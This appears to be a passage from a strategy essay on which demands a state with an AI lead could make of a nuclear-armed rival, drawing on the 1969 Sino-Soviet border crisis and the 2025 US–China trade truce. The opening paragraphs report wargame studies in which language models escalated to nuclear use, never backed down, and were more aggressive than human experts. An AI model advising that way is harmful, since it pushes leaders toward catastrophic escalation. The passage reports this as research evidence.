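Unlike the deadline in an ultimatum, these time limits were part of the scenarios, such as a competition for resources that ended on a fixed date, so a model that was behind faced defeat unless something changed. That is closer to the position of a state that sees its deterrent eroding than to Putin's in August 2025, when he could expect to be no worse off if the deadline passed. Because Payne attached the limits to particular scenarios, the results also cannot separate the effect of the time limits from the effect of the stakes. The sample is small, at a few games per model, and newer models have since replaced all three.

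They are even weaker evidence about governments. Payne cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. A model that launches a nuclear weapon in a game faces no real consequences, and has no generals or allies arguing with it. Leaders of nuclear-armed states have also backed down, which the models never did. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, and Sharif withdrew his soldiers from Kargil in 1999.

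The results are more directly relevant to governments that ask AI for advice in a crisis. If the advisers on both sides resembled these models, they might not advise a leader who set a deadline to extend it, or the target to comply.

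## Which demands a nuclear-armed rival could accept

When Khrushchev withdrew from Cuba and Sharif withdrew from Kargil, each was undoing something his country had recently done. In 1969 the Soviet Union got a different kind of concession from China, and in 2025 China and the United States each got something from the other.

### Bringing China to the table, 1969

The fighting began on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol there on 2 March 1969 and killed a number of border guards. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) uses Chinese, Russian and American records to reconstruct what followed. Soviet forces on the border had been growing, and Mao Zedong meant the ambush as a warning that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw it as unprovoked aggression by a much weaker country. On 15 March the two armies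 fought a far larger battle on the island. Soviet forces probably started it, and they fired about 10,000 artillery rounds.

Moscow then mixed offers of talks with nuclear threats. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to put him through. Moscow sent formal proposals on 29 March and 11 April, and Beijing answered the second by advising the Soviets to calm down. Meanwhile, Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the power of Soviet nuclear missiles, while Soviet officials denied threatening anyone. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, thought it was all for show. In May China said it would negotiate if Moscow first admitted that the tsars had imposed the border treaties on a weak China, a condition Moscow had rejected in 1964.

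Over the summer the Soviet Union moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the Xinjiang border. Five days later a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about such an attack. China began preparing air-raid shelters and evacuations the same day. Gerson thinks the news convinced Beijing, which had dismissed the radio broadcasts, that the threat was serious, because a state would be unlikely to ask others about an attack it wasn't considering.

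The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a Soviet first strike could have destroyed. China relied instead on the threat of an endless ground war, which worried Soviet leaders much more than its nuclear weapons did. In September Kosygin, who was in Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral, asked for a meeting, and Mao agreed after considering it for several days. Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and formal border talks opened on 20 October.

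By then the threats had frightened China more than Moscow intended. Chinese leaders reviewed the minutes of the airport meeting and noticed that Kosygin had never firmly ruled out a nuclear strike. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack and that the Soviet delegation's plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. The leadership left Beijing in mid-October. On 18 October Lin put China's nuclear forces on alert without asking Mao first, and he refused to sleep until the Soviet plane had landed. By Gerson's account, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on alert. The order included one type of missile that was not yet in service.

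Gerson found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike. If it had not, it would have given up almost nothing by making a plain written promise not to launch one, and that promise might have prevented the alert. Zhou had proposed something similar in a letter on 18 September, asking that both sides promise not to attack each other, including with nuclear forces.

Gerson calls the crisis a rare success for nuclear compellence, but Moscow only got China to negotiate. Beijing kept its claims, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that the two sides reached no conclusive settlement for more than a decade. When they agreed on most of the border in 1991, Zhenbao went to China. A Hoover Institution account gives the threats less credit. It treats Ho's funeral as the opening both governments needed and concludes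 that neither gained anything meaningful. Even on Gerson's reading, the Soviet Union did not win Zhenbao, an uninhabited island, from a rival whose nuclear arsenal it could probably have destroyed. A state with an AI lead should expect to win less from a rival with a secure second strike.

### The trade clash of 2025

In the 2025 trade dispute between the United States and China, neither side made nuclear threats, and each had something the other needed. The United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in February, citing China's role in supplying chemicals for fentanyl. In April China restricted exports of certain rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and greatly widened the restrictions in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States had just extended its export blacklist, which covers chip-making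 equipment among other things, to affiliates of the companies already on it. President Trump responded to the October controls by threatening a further 100 per cent tariff.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and both made concessions. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the blacklist extension for a year. Both also dropped measures against each other's shipping, and China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. Trump dropped the 100 per cent tariff and halved the fentanyl tariff, which lowered the overall American rate on Chinese goods from about 57 per cent to 47, according to VOVWORLD's *US reveals details of trade deal with China* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) reports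 that China kept a 10 per cent surcharge on American goods.

Each government mostly gave up a threat or restriction that was only weeks old. Neither gave up anything it had long relied on, and Washington kept its main controls on advanced chips. But Washington had to trade because China, though behind in chips, controlled materials that American factories could not quickly get elsewhere. A country leading in AI could face the same problem, since its lead would not remove every such dependence.

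The two sides have argued about the terms since. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* reports that the White House listed broader Chinese concessions than the first accounts of the meeting did, including licences that it called the "de facto removal" of older mineral controls. Eleven months later, Washington was still asking for rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was meeting its soybean pledge but falling short on other farm products.

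The truce has survived these complaints. In September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months, and China confirmed its part on 9 November, the day before the old terms ran out, according to Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). Washington also renewed its own suspensions. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs*, reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. They had a point, since a government has less reason to make concessions to get restrictions removed if it sees its rival creating them to trade away.

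### Why these demands were acceptable

Alexander George used the term "coercive diplomacy" for backing a demand with limited threats, and preferably with rewards, to avoid a war. He thought it easiest to persuade an opponent to stop short of its goal, harder to make it undo what it had done, and hardest to make it change its government. Moscow's 1969 demand that China attend talks was easier to accept than any of these, because China could attend without giving up its goal.

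China could also have walked out of the border talks, just as either government can restore its trade restrictions today. A target that can reverse a concession has less reason to fear the next demand. In the earlier example, an even chance of further demands raised the target's critical risk from 1 per cent to 3. If the target can take the concession back when the leader asks for more, yielding has not weakened it, and its critical risk should stay close to 1 per cent.

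The accepted demands left the regime and the arsenal alone, and anyone could see whether the target had complied. In 1969 the demand did not target China's nuclear forces, but the threats did, and they led to the alert. Moscow offered China little in return except an end to the danger, in words too vague for Mao to trust, while the Busan terms listed what each side would receive and until when. But the Busan terms must be renewed, so every few months each government must wonder whether the other will demand more.

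### Eight demands in order of difficulty

The table applies these tests to demands that an AI leader might make, starting with the easiest to accept. The answers are estimates for a rival such as China, with a secure second strike and its own AI industry.

| Demand | Cost to the target | How the leader could check | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not attack our AI sites | The option of sabotage | Easily for missiles, poorly for cyberattacks | Yes, if the promise is mutual |
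| Report serious AI incidents | Some secrecy and embarrassment | Mostly through its own spies | Yes, in loose terms |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | It could not | Yes |
| Stop copying our models | A cheap way to catch up | By watching its own customers | A promise, partly kept |
| Accept a mutual, inspected limit on training | Secrecy and some progress | Inspectors, chip counts, power use | Perhaps, after long talks |
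| Halt frontier AI alone | The best means of protecting its deterrent | The same, against more determined cheating | No |
| Surrender territory | Land, prestige and perhaps the regime | Easily | No |
| Give up missile submarines | Much of its second strike | Fairly easily | No, and perhaps a nuclear alert |

A promise not to attack AI sites only requires the target to refrain from acting, so demanding one is closer to deterrence than to compellence. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement about nuclear installations in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. But the target gives up more by making this promise if it thinks the leader's AI project will lead to the target's overthrow, because sabotage may then be its last resort. The target would probably honor such an agreement while it expected to keep up with the leader, and become more likely to break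 it once it no longer did.

China has already accepted a weak version of the demand to report incidents, agreeing to a channel but not to any rule about when it must be used. Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents, and within a week both governments had agreed to set up a channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. The governments did not even have to use the same name for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council on an "AI" one. In mid-November their public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert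 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Xi and President Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this was easy because neither leader would have considered giving up that decision anyway. In China, the decision belongs to Xi as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Nobody could verify the promise without inspecting a rival's command system, which no nuclear power would allow. North Korea would give up more by accepting the same demand, because its law provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attacks its command system, and Kim Jong Un has most reason to fear the state with the best AI.

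A demand to stop copying is different because the target gains by cheating. In the nearest precedent, Xi and President Obama promised in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. A Chinese government could make a similar promise about training on the outputs of American models and let its companies find ways around it. The AI leader may do better to restrict access to its own models, because that doesn't depend on a rival's promise.

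The inspected limit on training is the most ambitious demand on the list with a reasonable chance of success. The target will press for a limit as high as the leader's biggest model, which would let it catch up while the leader stands still. The leader will press for a lower one, which would leave it with models that its rival may never match. Either limit would weaken as better methods get more from the same computing power. Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on their arsenals, and New START allowed each of them up to 18 on-site inspections a year. But the computation used in training is harder to count than warheads, and the talks could easily outlast a lead of a few months.

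Better spying would not make the last three demands much easier. Anyone can see whether an army has left a province, and satellites can show a shipyard cutting up a submarine. After the Cold War, Russia took American money to dismantle more than 30 old missile submarines, but treaties limited both countries' nuclear forces at the time, and Russia kept the submarines it needed. A demand that a rival unilaterally give up its remaining submarines would suggest that the leader was preparing a first strike, and the rival might respond as Lin Biao did. A demand for a unilateral halt to frontier AI could look like slower preparation for the same strike. A state might hand back territory it had seized a few months earlier, as Pakistan did, but China refused in 1969 even to abandon a territorial claim.

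### The case for asking for less

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that avoids the harder demands. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before responding, and their Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. It would protect the AI industry and counter rivals' weapons to deter conflict and keep American options open however AI develops, without slowing AI progress. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also written for RAND, likewise puts resilience and risk management at the centre of a competitive strategy.

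A state that could withstand sabotage and counter its rival's new weapons would have little need to make that rival halt its AI programme. It could make only the demands at the top of the table. But nobody knows whether defences will keep pace with new weapons, and backup data centres will not do much to reassure a leader that expects to be helpless against a rival's superintelligence.

Mazarr would add assurance. Besides promising not to attack Chinese AI projects, the United States would visibly refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate others and work with China on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Assurance directly helps the leading state win concessions, because a target that expects no further demands loses less by accepting the present one.

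Critics can object that modest demands waste a temporary advantage, and that a state ahead for only a year should use the year to get something large. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment will bring overwhelming power to use or waste. Officials may not agree. In crisis games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players' views on how much the first state to reach AGI would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but endanger stability with China.

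Suppose the leader can demand something worth 5, with a 90 per cent chance of success, or something worth 30, with a 20 per cent chance. The modest demand is worth 4.5 on average and the ambitious one 6, so the critics are right if the leader can drop the ambitious demand after a refusal without losing anything. But suppose the leader presses on after a refusal, and nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000. If pressing on carries a 0.2 per cent risk of war, the ambitious demand is worth only 4.4. If the risk is 1 per cent, it is worth minus 2. An ambitious demand therefore makes sense only for a leader prepared to accept a refusal, which is a good reason to make it in private.

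The objection is strongest on the inspected limit, where a state might hope to get better terms while it is ahead. The Cold War gives little support for that hope. Washington asked for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and Moscow refused. The two governments signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal.
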